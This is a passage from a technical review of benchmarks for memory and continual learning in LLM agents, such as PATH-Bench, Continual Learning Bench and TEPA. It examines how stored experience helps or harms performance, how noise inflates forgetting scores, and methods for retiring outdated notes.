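Order can matter partly because it determines which records stay in the store. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, stored the same records of a user's conversations in their original order and in reverse. One of their stores grouped similar records and kept only the latest arrival in each group, so reversing the order changed almost everything it kept. Where one order had removed the only record that supported the right answer, accuracy was 21%, and restoring that record raised it to 88%. They also asked each question several times with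 the same store and subtracted the disagreement among those answers, to avoid counting ordinary variation as an effect of order. They chose the latest-only store to isolate the problem, and a store that never discards anything would not lose records this way.

Task order hardly affects other agents. In *EASE* (2026), an agent that curates its own skills solved between 54.2% and 57.5% of the same 120 household tasks across six orders, a smaller spread than between identical GitLab runs. The agent in *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) solved 85.0% of its 80 tasks in one order and 83.8% in another, a difference of one task. But it solved every task on two of its three benchmarks in both orders, and tasks that easy are unlikely to reveal an effect.

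Task order seems to matter for some methods and some streams, but randomly reshuffling tasks cannot show which part of the history causes the harm.

### Estimating which tasks help and which harm

Yang and colleagues took tasks from two existing benchmarks. In BigCodeBench, the model writes a Python program in a single reply and either passes or fails. In WildToolBench, each task is a four-turn conversation that requires software tools, and the score is the share of subtasks completed. The researchers removed tasks that left strong models little room to improve, then kept 120 from each benchmark.

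For every ordered pair of tasks, they placed task i in the prompt as a worked example and measured how the score on task j changed:

M(i, j) = S(j given i) − S(j alone)

Suppose a model passes task j in two of five attempts without an example and in four of five after seeing task i. Then M(i, j) = 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, so task i helps task j. Task j may not help task i, so M(j, i) must be measured separately.

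Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.0) were each run on every pair with five seeds. The sign of each model's average for a pair counted as one vote for helpful, neutral or harmful. A pair received a label if at least two votes matched, and was dropped if all three differed. About 86% of the code pairs and 84% of the tool pairs received a label.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because three models picking among three labels at random would produce a majority for 78% of pairs. The published agreement rates imply that all three models agreed on only about 29% of the labelled code pairs and 23% of the labelled tool pairs, compared with 14% if they had voted at random. The method also sets no minimum effect size, so on a pass-or-fail task, one lucky pass in five attempts is enough to turn a neutral vote into a helpful one.

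The labels are more reliable for groups of tasks than for single tasks. When Yang and colleagues placed 3, 6, 9 or 12 helpful tasks before each of 50 code tasks, the score rose by 8.8 to 13.7 points. The same numbers of harmful tasks lowered it by 9.9 to 15.9 points, while random tasks changed it by less than 4. So a history made mostly of "harmful" tasks probably contains misleading material, even if many of the labels are wrong. They ran this check only on code, and only with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

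Seeing one complete example also only approximates how an agent uses its experience, because the agent may reduce the same task to a general rule or never retrieve it.

### One probe task instead of a full matrix

Each sequence starts with the agent attempting the probe task before it has any experience, which gives the cold score. The agent then works through five tasks that should help with the probe and attempts the probe again, which gives the warm score. It then works through 100 more tasks, repeating the probe after every 6 to 12 of them. In a helpful history, 70% of these 100 tasks are labeled helpful for that probe, and in a harmful history, 70% are labeled harmful. The remaining 30% come at random from the other two groups.

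With an average interval of nine tasks, the probe returns about 11 times during the long history. The whole sequence takes about 118 attempts, 105 on ordinary tasks and 13 on the probe. Filling in a performance matrix for a stream of 100 tasks would take 10,000 test attempts (100 × 100), plus the 100 from which the agent learns.

Yang and colleagues built 50 sequences for each benchmark and type of history, and ran each five times. That makes 250 runs per agent, or about 29,500 attempts instead of 2.5 million. Mapping the helpful and harmful pairs takes another 120 × 119 × 3 × 5 = 214,200 attempts per benchmark, about as many as 21 full matrices. But the mapping is done only once, every agent can use the same map, and no agent has to work through a long history to produce it.

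The drawback of this saving is that each sequence shows what happens to only one task. The probe attempts also never update the agent's stored state, which keeps the agent from remembering the answer but also from learning from the probe. The agent can therefore forget only the benefit of five related tasks, which is narrower than a skill it has practised.

### How the eight agents did

Four of the eight agents were also in the pilot. Of the other four, SimpleMem compresses past interactions into short guidance, MemRL learns from rewards which memories are useful, and AutoSkill and SkillClaw build skill libraries. All eight ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the stateless baseline is that model alone. The baseline averaged about 70% on code sequences with helpful histories, 68% on code sequences with harmful ones, and about 43% on both kinds of tool sequence. The table gives each agent's gain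 in points over the whole sequence.

| Agent | Code, helpful | Code, harmful | Tools, helpful | Tools, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | −0.21 | −0.30 | +2.72 | +2.32 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | +0.34 | +0.18 | −1.10 | −1.33 |
| Clin | −1.26 | −0.56 | +3.49 | +3.40 |
| AWM | −4.62 | −5.72 | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| SimpleMem | −1.20 | −1.23 | +3.38 | +3.21 |
| MemRL | +0.84 | +1.22 | +1.57 | +1.82 |
| AutoSkill | +3.75 | +3.34 | −0.42 | −0.29 |
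| SkillClaw | +0.57 | +1.79 | −1.69 | −2.15 |

Stored experience lowered the score in 15 of the 32 cells, and only MemRL beat the bare model in all four columns. The type of history makes little difference here, as expected, because a task is helpful or harmful only in relation to the probe, and the probe accounts for about a tenth of the attempts.

Yang and colleagues conclude that specific past examples suit code, while general rules and procedures suit conversations with tools. AutoSkill's lead on code and Clin's on tools fit this. But on tools, BGE-M3 RAG, which retrieves raw records of past tasks, gained more than two points, while AWM, which extracts general procedures, gained almost nothing. The experiment used only two benchmarks and one model, so the pattern could also come from another difference between the benchmarks.

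The probe scores were meant to show the effect of the history. Forward transfer in this experiment is the average of the later probe scores minus the cold score. HippoRAG-v2 had the best forward transfer under harmful code histories, at 7.03 points, but its forgetting score was 16.15 points. All eight agents fell below their warm score under harmful code histories. Five still did under helpful ones, and only HippoRAG-v2 and SimpleMem stayed clearly above it.

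### How noise can look like forgetting

PATH-Bench scores forgetting by comparing each later probe with the warm score and counting only the drops:

forgetting = average of max(0, warm − later)

Backward transfer is the mirror image and counts only the rises:

backward transfer = average of max(0, later − warm)

A score that counts drops and ignores rises is positive even when nothing has changed. For example, an agent might pass a probe 70% of the time, however much experience it has. If it attempts the probe once after the warm-up and once later, it will pass and then fail in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases, so its forgetting score is 21 points although it has forgotten nothing. Averaging five runs before discarding the rises reduces this to about 11 points, which is still as large as most of the published scores. Yang and colleagues do not state whether they averaged before or after discarding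 the rises.

The true noise floor is probably lower than in this illustration, because real probes differ in difficulty and a probe that an agent always passes or always fails adds no noise. Measuring the floor would require the forgetting score of an agent without memory. The results table omits this score for the bare model, even though the bare model attempted the same sequences, including the probes.

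Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, using EvoPathBench, a benchmark of simulated trading tasks. They use the same kind of cut score and compare an agent's performance before and after three unrelated tasks. Their agent without memory "forgot" on 23.6% of the paths, with an average loss of 0.926 on the benchmark's scale, while its uncut average fell by only 0.082. They therefore subtract this agent's loss from every other agent's. After this, eight of the nine other methods appear to forget less than the agent without memory, which has nothing to forget. Memory may make an agent more consistent, which also lowers the noise, so the subtraction doesn't fully solve the problem.

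The same bias occurs when researchers compare a model before and after further training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that two models guessing at random on two-option questions will appear to show 25% forgetting. They estimate how much apparent forgetting guessing would cause and subtract it. That works for multiple-choice tests, but a programming task has no fixed list of options for calculating the chance of a lucky guess.

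PATH-Bench's published figures allow a simpler repair. Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer puts the rises and drops back into one sum, which gives the average uncut change since the warm score. The noise in that sum cancels on average. The table shows both measures for the code probes, in points.

| Agent | Forgetting, helpful | Uncut change, helpful | Forgetting, harmful | Uncut change, harmful |
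|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | 11.51 | −5.30 | 18.06 | −14.93 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 5.32 | +4.99 | 16.15 | −10.16 |
| Clin | 10.13 | −2.38 | 16.16 | −9.80 |
| AWM | 8.50 | −2.68 | 12.53 | −7.15 |
| SimpleMem | 7.88 | +1.84 | 12.70 | −5.78 |
| MemRL | 9.00 | −2.83 | 10.61 | −2.64 |
| AutoSkill | 7.04 | −0.13 | 7.90 | −0.47 |
| SkillClaw | 7.99 | −1.49 | 11.10 | −3.53 |

Under helpful histories, HippoRAG-v2 has a forgetting score of 5.32, although its probe performance rose by about 5 points. AutoSkill has a forgetting score of 7.04, although its performance barely changed. If every probe had a pass rate of 70%, the average of 250 warm scores would have a standard error of about 3 points. Chance could therefore explain all the drops under helpful histories, but it is unlikely to explain the larger drops under harmful ones.

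On the tool tasks, the uncut changes are all smaller than 3.5 points, and four of the eight agents did slightly better after harmful histories than after helpful ones. Either interference is weaker in these tasks or the labels are less accurate.

### Did the harmful histories cause the falls?

Scores do fall under harmful code histories, but the contrast with the helpful ones is harder to interpret. Forward transfer compares the later probes with the cold score, and the uncut change compares them with the warm score. Subtracting the uncut change from forward transfer gives the improvement during the five-task warm-up.

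For HippoRAG-v2 under harmful histories, that is 7.03 + 10.16 ≈ 17.2 points gained from the warm-up. The agent lost about 10 of those points over the next 100 tasks and finished about 7 above where it began, which explains how it could have both the best forward transfer and heavy forgetting.

In the sequences with helpful histories, the same agent's score fell by 0.4 points during the warm-up. Across all eight agents, the warm-up raised scores by an average of 2.4 points before a helpful history and 9.8 points before a harmful one. The histories cannot have caused this difference, since they hadn't started yet. The agents therefore had larger gains to lose in the harmful condition. Six of the eight finished further above their cold scores after harmful histories than after helpful ones.

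The likely reason is that the two conditions used different probes. A probe used in both would need one history of 70 tasks that harm it and another of 70 that help it, but each benchmark has only 119 other tasks, so this is impossible unless tasks repeat within a history. The bare model has no memory for a history to affect, yet it averaged 2.5 points lower on the harmful code sequences, which also suggests that the tasks differed.

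Some of the contrast remains after allowing for this. AWM and SkillClaw gained nothing from the warm-up in either condition, so they started from similar positions. Both fell further under harmful histories, by 4.5 and 2.0 points. In both conditions, AutoSkill gained about 7 points and kept nearly all of them.

A second experiment compares the histories more fairly because it uses the same probe throughout. The agent attempts the probe three times, working through a block of five tasks after the first attempt and another after the second. Each block is either all helpful or all harmful, which gives four combinations. Yang and colleagues ran 30 matched sequences on code, five times each.

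One helpful block raised the probe score of all eight agents. After one harmful block, Clin, MemRL, AutoSkill and SkillClaw still improved, but the other four declined, and BGE-M3 RAG lost 14.7 points. Seven of the eight agents recovered when a helpful block followed a harmful one, and five lost part of their gains when the order was reversed.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as a recency effect, in which the latest five tasks outweigh the earlier ones. The changes are consistent with that, but an agent that weighted all ten tasks equally would also tend to improve after good experience and decline after bad. A sharper test would compare the final scores after helpful-then-harmful and harmful-then-helpful orderings of the same ten tasks. If only the total experience mattered, the two scores would be equal.

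If recent entries influence the agent most, an operator could restore a lost skill with a few well-chosen tasks. But if every entry counts equally, misleading entries will keep doing harm until someone removes them or the agent stops retrieving them.

### Filtering experience before the agent uses it

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called Selective Experience Use, which leaves the store unchanged and filters what comes out of it. The agent retrieves its memories as usual. Before they reach the prompt, a separate call to DeepSeek-V4-Flash compares them with the current task and chooses one of three actions:

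- Keep the material as it is, if it is relevant, concise and consistent with the task.
- Abstract it into a short summary, if it contains something useful but is too long or too closely tied to an earlier task.
- Ignore it, if it has no real connection to the task or would probably mislead.

The main text describes a decision about each retrieved item, but the filter's prompt requires a single decision about the whole bundle. If a useful note about a database arrives with four misleading ones, the filter can't keep the useful note and drop the rest. It can only try to separate them by writing a summary, which applies only to the current task and never goes back into the store.

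They tested the filter with HippoRAG-v2, AWM and AutoSkill on 20 of the 50 sequences in each condition. Forgetting scores fell in all 12 combinations of agent, benchmark and history, by up to 16.84 points on code and 3.76 on tools. Forward transfer improved in 10 of them and the average score in 8.

The noise problem affects these results too. For AutoSkill under harmful code histories, forgetting fell by 4.05 points, but backward transfer fell by 4.68. The change since the warm score, counting both gains and losses, therefore became slightly worse, and the lower forgetting score reflects steadier results rather than better retention. The same happened to AWM on tools under both types of history.

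The two largest reductions in forgetting occurred mainly because the agents had gained less beforehand and so had less to lose. Under harmful code histories, the filter reduced HippoRAG-v2's forgetting by 16.84 points and AWM's by 13.07. The other published changes imply that it also reduced each agent's gain between the cold and warm probes by about 12 points. Measured from the cold score, HippoRAG-v2 finished 3.3 points higher with the filter than without it, and AWM 1.7 points higher. These improvements are much smaller than the forgetting scores suggest.

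A filter that ignored everything would also lower the forgetting score, since the agent would then behave like the bare model. It would help agents whose memory does harm and hurt those whose memory is useful. The average scores on code partly fit that pattern. AWM, which without the filter did far worse than the bare model, gained 2.9 points under helpful histories and 4.8 under harmful ones. AutoSkill, the strongest agent on code, lost 2.2 and 3.3 points, which is most of its original advantage. Counting how often the filter chose each action, and comparing it with one that discards the same share of bundles at random, could show whether it selects well or just reduces the influence of memory.

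## When the environment changes midway: Continual Learning Bench and a test with reversed facts

In the AgentStream and PATH-Bench experiments, the facts behind the tasks never change. Real companies raise prices, reorganise databases and rewrite refund policies, and any of these changes can make an agent's notes wrong. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) builds changes like these into six streams with 301 problems in total. Each stream stays within one domain and has a hidden structure that an agent can work out from experience but could not have learned in training.

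| Stream | Problems | What the agent can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, including those now silent | More channels become active |
| Software repair | 19 | The layout and test commands of a code repository | A second repository replaces the first |
| Survival estimates for a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival | Each of five studies records different variables |
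| Database questions | 40 | Where and how the data is stored | A migration alters the database |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | The opponent changes four times |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates for groups of products | The agent sees a different store each year |

In the radio, survival and sales streams, the facts stay the same and the agent only sees a new part of them, so it should keep its old notes. In the poker and database streams, things the agent has learned stop being true.

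### What a stream needs in order to measure learning

Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for admitting a stream:

- Headroom: every system should start well below the maximum score because it doesn't know this environment, and a stronger model should not be able to make up for that.
- Shared structure: the problems must have something in common that the agent can discover and reuse without being told what it is.
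- A way to learn: early problems must produce information, such as error messages or test results, that helps with later ones.

Existing benchmarks usually fail the second condition, because their designers choose varied, independent problems. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest. Solving the first problem hardly helps with the second, so we can't judge an agent's ability to learn from its failure to improve over the contest.

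That is a good reason not to measure learning on a chain of existing benchmarks, but such a chain can still show harm. AgentStream chained six benchmarks and found that ACE, which keeps its lessons in a growing playbook, did worse when the tasks were mixed. Continual Learning Bench never mixes its domains, so it cannot show whether notes about poker interfere with software repair.

Poker also fits the headroom condition poorly. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.6 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) per hand, GPT-5.4 won 1.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 0.4. General ability clearly has a large effect on results in that stream, so the raw scores are a poor measure of learning.

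### A database that changes after twenty questions

The database holds Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments in ten tables. A domain expert wrote 40 questions about it. Before answering each one, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries in SQL, the standard language for databases.

The agent gets no description of the tables, and their names are obscure. The electronics reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, where the vrf column records whether a purchase was verified. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while the other prices are in dollars. One column of average ratings is out of date and mostly empty.

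A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), which tested a later method on this stream, gives an example from question 7, on how many office products have reviews but no entry in the attributes data. An agent without memory added a wrong condition, answered 188 after seven queries and scored 0. With ordinary memory, the agent reached the right answer, 267, after nine queries and scored 0.40. The agent needed only two queries, and scored 0.87, when a separate agent had checked the stored notes against the live database. This is one selected case, but it shows that a note can save queries, prevent an error, or do both.

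After question 20, the researchers migrate the database:

- Electronics products get a new price column with updated prices, but the old column stays.
- Office product reviews get a new column for verified purchases, which is filled in for only 70% of them.
- In the musical instrument reviews, the date is split into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original dates disappear.
- The attributes table for musical instruments gets the ending "_legacy" and loses some rows, and a new table takes over its role.

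The renamed table is the easier problem, because a query using the old name fails and the agent can see that something is wrong. A query on the old electronics price column still runs and returns plausible but outdated prices. An agent that trusts its notes has no reason to look further until it learns that its answer was wrong.

The paper describes the migration as something the agent must detect, but Asawa said in the talk that the model is told about it and gets feedback on wrong answers. The stream therefore mainly tests whether an agent can sort its notes into valid and outdated ones. A deployed agent may get neither the warning nor the feedback.

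### Gain and normalised gain

As in AgentStream, the gain is the score with stored state minus the score of the stateless baseline, here the same system with its state wiped before every problem. Asawa and colleagues calculate it for each problem separately, so the problem's difficulty largely cancels out. The six streams use different units, such as big blinds and forecasting error, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

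normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If an agent scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also gets 25%, although its score rose by only a third as much. A gain can't exceed 100%, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.75 counts as −150%, so one bad stream can outweigh several good ones in an average.

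Gain alone can also make a system that starts badly look better than it is. Asawa and colleagues therefore report a normalised reward as well, which replaces each system's own baseline with the score of GPT-5.4 without memory.

### Results for twelve systems

The simplest system, called plain context in the table, keeps its full history in the context window. With Notepad, the model maintains its own notes, which the harness puts into the prompt at each step. Mem0 extracts short memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, hold one long conversation and compact it as it grows. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the cost covers one run through all six streams.

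| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $31.5 |
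| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14.3 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% | $15.2 |

All twelve systems gained from experience on average. In AgentStream, by contrast, a quarter of the runs did no better with memory, even when every task was of one kind. The difference is to be expected, since Asawa and colleagues chose streams in which experience ought to help. Even so, the best system captured only a quarter of the available improvement. ACE cost more than any other system and gained little.

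Results differ greatly between streams, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the normalised gain in each stream for five of the systems, calculated from the published totals.

| Stream | Plain context, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 24% | 23% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Software | 23% | 8% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
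| Survival | 7% | 16% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
| Database | 25% | 11% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Poker | 3% | −25% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Sales | 71% | 75% | 57% | 42% | 13% |

Nearly half of the winning 25.4% comes from the 12 sales forecasts. In that stream, the agent receives only one store's sales for the past year, and older files disappear unless the agent saves them. Much of the gain there probably comes from having more data, which is useful but different from learning to do a task better.

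The notepad did the clearest harm in poker. Over the 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds without memory, only 115 with its notepad, and 340 with its full history in context. Since the full history did no harm, the problem probably lies in what the model wrote about its opponents, or in how long it trusted its notes after the opponent changed.

### Does plain context beat memory systems?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms systems built to manage memory. With Sonnet 4.6, plain context clearly gained more than Notepad. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Notepad gained more, although the intervals overlap. With GPT-5.4, plain context and Mem0 gained almost exactly the same amount.

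On reward, plain context leads Mem0, 20.1% to 15.1%. The two measures give different rankings because they use different baselines. Mem0's own stateless run scored lower than the one for plain context, which made Mem0's improvement look larger. The reward intervals are wide, at ±9.1 points for plain context and ±6.4 for Mem0, so this lead could be due to chance.

The baselines are a weak point throughout. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with memory but only once without it, because the order of the problems can't affect an agent that remembers nothing. However, a model's answers still vary from run to run. In the survival stream, the five systems that use GPT-5.4 scored totals between 0.38 and 1.38 without memory, out of a maximum of 3.24, though some of this spread may come from differences in their prompts. ACE's total with memory was 0.76, which is a gain over its own baseline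 of 0.38 but would be a loss against the 0.99 that plain context scored without memory. The error ranges for gains on the separate streams leave out this uncertainty, since each is identical to the range for the corresponding reward.

Plain context also has an advantage in short streams. The streams range from 12 to 120 problems, so much of the history fits in the context window, and a system that compresses it risks losing details for little benefit. Bajaj (2026), in *Measure Learning at Steady State*, tested plain context on 174 questions about a Formula 1 database that never changes. With GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, plain context reduced the average number of queries per question from about 4.5 to 1.1, but correct answers rose only from about 66 to 74. The history grew to 95,000 tokens, and the total cost rose from about $4.50 to $9.92. With GPT-5.6 Terra, also from OpenAI, correct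 answers rose from 63 to 87 and the cost tripled.

Plain context therefore still worked after 174 questions, but it had become expensive. Bajaj also argues that short tests understate the benefit of memory, because the Luna agent saved 4.6 queries per question over the last 40 questions and only 2.7 over the first 40. Most of that difference comes from the baseline, which rose from 4.0 queries per question to 5.6, while the agent with memory improved only from 1.2 to 1.0. Earlier questions can't affect an agent without memory, so the later questions were probably harder.

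In late November 2026, the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the original twelve systems, although several newer generations of models had appeared. Its averages differ somewhat from the paper's. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 now leads plain context on gain, 22.4% to 18.9%, and with Sonnet 4.6, plain context and Claude Code are tied at 24.1%. The page's scores for the radio stream match the paper's, so the changes must come from the other streams or from how Snorkel AI combines them. A ranking that changes this easily can't support a general claim about which kind of memory is best, but the results do show that anyone proposing a memory system should compare it with plain context.

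### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

Asawa and colleagues also divide the normalised gain into two parts. The stability part comes from the first problem after each change, when the agent has only its older experience to rely on. The plasticity part comes from all the other problems, when the agent has already had some feedback on the new situation. With n problems in a stream, the two parts are:

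stability = (sum of gains on first problems / n) / (maximum − stateless)

plasticity = (sum of gains on all other problems / n) / (maximum − stateless)

The two parts, stability and plasticity, add up to the normalised gain. Notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability, while plain context and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, which Asawa and colleagues interpret as a loss of information at each change.

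However, the stability part depends on very few problems. In the database stream, only questions 1 and 21 count as the first after a change, and the agent has no experience yet at question 1, so the whole measure depends on question 21. If GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1 there with memory and 0 without it, the average gain would rise by 1/40, or about 3 points after dividing by the room for improvement. A small stability part can therefore simply reflect how rarely the environment changes.

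It also measures something different from the stability described at the start of this reference, because the agent faces a new situation at question 21 and does best by keeping valid facts and dropping outdated ones. Measuring retention separately would require old problems to come back, as two of the poker opponents do.

### Early beliefs and overreactions

Asawa and colleagues say that agents commonly keep wrong beliefs they formed early, even after feedback that their answers are wrong. They don't report how often this happens, and the two failures they describe in detail are of other kinds.

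In the sales stream, an agent received an overall score of 0.945 and decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It changed its forecast to about 230 a year with no growth. When the next score was 0.936, it decided it had predicted too few and forecast growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. The agent gave the latest result too much weight relative to what it had seen over several years.

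The other failure comes from the survival stream, where the agent has to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, some of which the current study doesn't measure. By study 15, the agent still had notes from earlier studies that covered the missing variables, but it didn't see that they applied. It concluded that 28 of the groups belonged to "a different study schema", gave them all the same estimate, and scored 0.005.

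Asawa suggested in the talk, as an intuition, that an agent may find a belief harder to revise after writing it to a file, because the agent has become confident in it. One could test this directly by giving two agents the same history, letting only one of them write notes, and counting how many problems each needs after a change before it stops using the old fact.

### How many stored notes do harm

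Total gain can't show which notes are harmful. To find them, Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, froze an agent's memory after question 30 of the database stream, ten questions after the migration, and split it into single claims. They then removed one claim at a time and ran the last ten questions with and without it, five times each. They counted a claim as harmful if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect was below zero.

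In the database stream, 11.7% of Mem0's claims and 20.2% of ACE's were harmful. The rates were higher for SkillOpt (25.9%) and Trace2Skill (32.7%), which turn experience into written skills. In the software and survival streams, rates ranged from 12.5% to 28.8%. If no claim had any effect, chance would flag only about 2.5%, so most of this harm is real. The method may also miss some harmful claims, because removing one of two similar misleading claims changes little while the other remains. Huang and Ma ran this test only with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and stronger models may be better at ignoring bad notes.

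Their own method, RIKA, controls which claims reach the agent. If the environment's output directly confirms a claim, such as the location of a price column, RIKA admits it immediately. It admits a generalisation only once supporting observations outnumber contradicting ones by three. Later contradictions count against any claim, even one already admitted, and RIKA deletes a claim that stays below its threshold for three updates in a row. Each claim also includes its scope, for example "in schema version 1", so after a migration it no longer applies but is still true. With RIKA, 3.7% of the claims in the database stream were harmful, compared with 22.1% in a version that admitted every claim immediately.

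Across all six streams, RIKA earned a normalised reward of 23.2% with GPT-5.4, compared with 18.3% for plain context, 14.0% for Mem0 and 6.7% for ACE. It also came first with the three other models that Huang and Ma tested. But in the database stream with GPT-5.4, Mem0 scored 0.431 and RIKA 0.351, so fewer harmful notes did not guarantee a better result.

Huang and Ma appear to have reused published results from Asawa and colleagues, since the GPT-5.4 scores for plain context, Mem0 and ACE match to three decimal places in five of the six streams. The comparisons are therefore less independent than they seem. The reported uncertainty differs, however. For plain context in the database stream, Huang and Ma give a 95% interval of ±0.018, while Asawa and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.043 per question. A 95% interval should be wider than the standard error. If the original figures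 are right, RIKA's lead of about 5 points with GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. Its first place with all four models is stronger evidence that the method works.

### What happens when every fact reverses

The migration leaves much of the database as it was, so old notes remain partly useful. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested a more extreme change. Their stream has four phases of 40 tasks, and in each task the agent must choose the right tool. The choice that works stays constant at first, changes slightly, reverses completely, and finally returns to what it was. Nothing in the task reveals that a change has occurred. The stateless baseline is the same agent with no stored entries. Over 50 random seeds, the success rates in the reversed phase were as follows:

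| Method | Success after full reversal |
|---|---|
| Keep every entry (append-only) | 0.210 |
| Overwrite an entry after a new success | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clear the memory after failures | 0.796 |
| Clear the memory exactly when the facts change | 0.812 |
| TEPA, which retires contradicted entries | 0.950 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because the outdated entries still concerned the same kind of task, so the retriever kept returning them and the agent kept following them. An agent without memory has to guess, but it sometimes guesses correctly.

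Zhou and colleagues express this as a condition. If the retriever shows the agent an outdated entry with probability ξ, and the agent then follows it with probability η, memory does more harm than good when:

ξ × η > b

Here b is the benefit from the entries that are still correct. Suppose an agent sees an outdated entry in 80% of its tasks and follows it in 75% of those cases. It then makes an error in 60% of its tasks, and its valid entries would have to raise its success rate by 60 points to make up for this.

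Overwriting failed for a different reason. In this test, the agent replaces an entry only after it succeeds with something new. As long as it follows the old entry, it keeps failing and so never replaces it.

TEPA breaks this cycle by counting failures as evidence. Each entry has a key, which is what the entry is about, and a value, which is the current claim. In the refund example, the key is "refund window" and the value is "30 days". TEPA counts the observations that support the entry (s) and those that conflict with it (f), and estimates how likely it is to be valid:

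q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule is slow to retire a well-established fact. With 20 supporting observations, q starts at 21/22, or about 0.95, and only falls below 0.3 after 49 conflicts. TEPA therefore has a second rule, based only on recent results. Once there are at least three, it retires the entry if fewer than 34% of them were successes. Retired entries go into an archive that the retriever ignores, and they can return if new evidence supports them.

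TEPA's success rate of 0.950 means it failed about 2 of the 40 tasks in the reversed phase, mostly just after the change. When Zhou and colleagues switched off retirement, the rate fell to 0.211, so retirement is necessary. But it doesn't explain the whole result. Clearing the memory at exactly the right moment also removes every outdated entry, and that reached only 0.812. TEPA must therefore also have been better at learning the new facts.

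Retiring entries slightly hurts performance when the facts are not reversed. TEPA led append-only memory by 74 points in the reversed phase but by only 16.7 points over the whole stream, so append-only memory must have done about 2 points better, on average, in the other three phases. These include the final phase, when the old facts were correct again.

### How far the result applies to language agents

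A fixed program, rather than a language model, made the choices in the reversal test. This isolates the effect of the memory, but the program couldn't give an entry less weight after several failures. A capable model might follow an outdated note less often, which would lower η. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with real data files and software tools and got nearly the same figures, 0.203 for append-only memory and 0.298 for none, but a fixed program chose the tools there too.

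They did use a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on questions about facts that had changed during a long text. Append-only memory answered 58.3% correctly, and TEPA answered 89.0%. Simply overwriting each fact with the latest one did as well as TEPA, because the text stated every new fact and the agent didn't need to discover it through failure. The comparison didn't include a run without memory, so it shows that outdated entries lower accuracy but not that they make memory worse than having none.

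TEPA did poorly on harder versions of these questions. When an answer required combining several facts, it scored 4%, compared with 8% for append-only memory. With a text of about 262,000 tokens, it scored 0%, compared with 35% for append-only memory. In a separate test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tries out entries before using them did no better overall than an agent with no memory. The agent with no memory could rely on the user's latest feedback.

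The method also needs to recognise when two notes are about the same thing. In the main test, the keys came from a fixed scheme. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of them, TEPA's success after reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777, still far above the baseline. Notes that an agent writes freely are harder to match. "Refund window: 30 days" and "customers have a month to return items" both conflict with a new 14-day rule, but a simple key might connect only the first to it.

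Even correct keys don't show whether a change will last. During the one-week holiday promotion that allows refunds for 60 days, TEPA could retire the 14-day rule after just a few approved late refunds. It could later restore the rule from the archive, but only after enough new evidence built up, and until then the agent might approve refunds that the company no longer allows. Including the promotion's dates in the key or scope would avoid this, if the agent knew them when it wrote the note.

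## When old tasks come back in a new form: the Continual-ARC experiment

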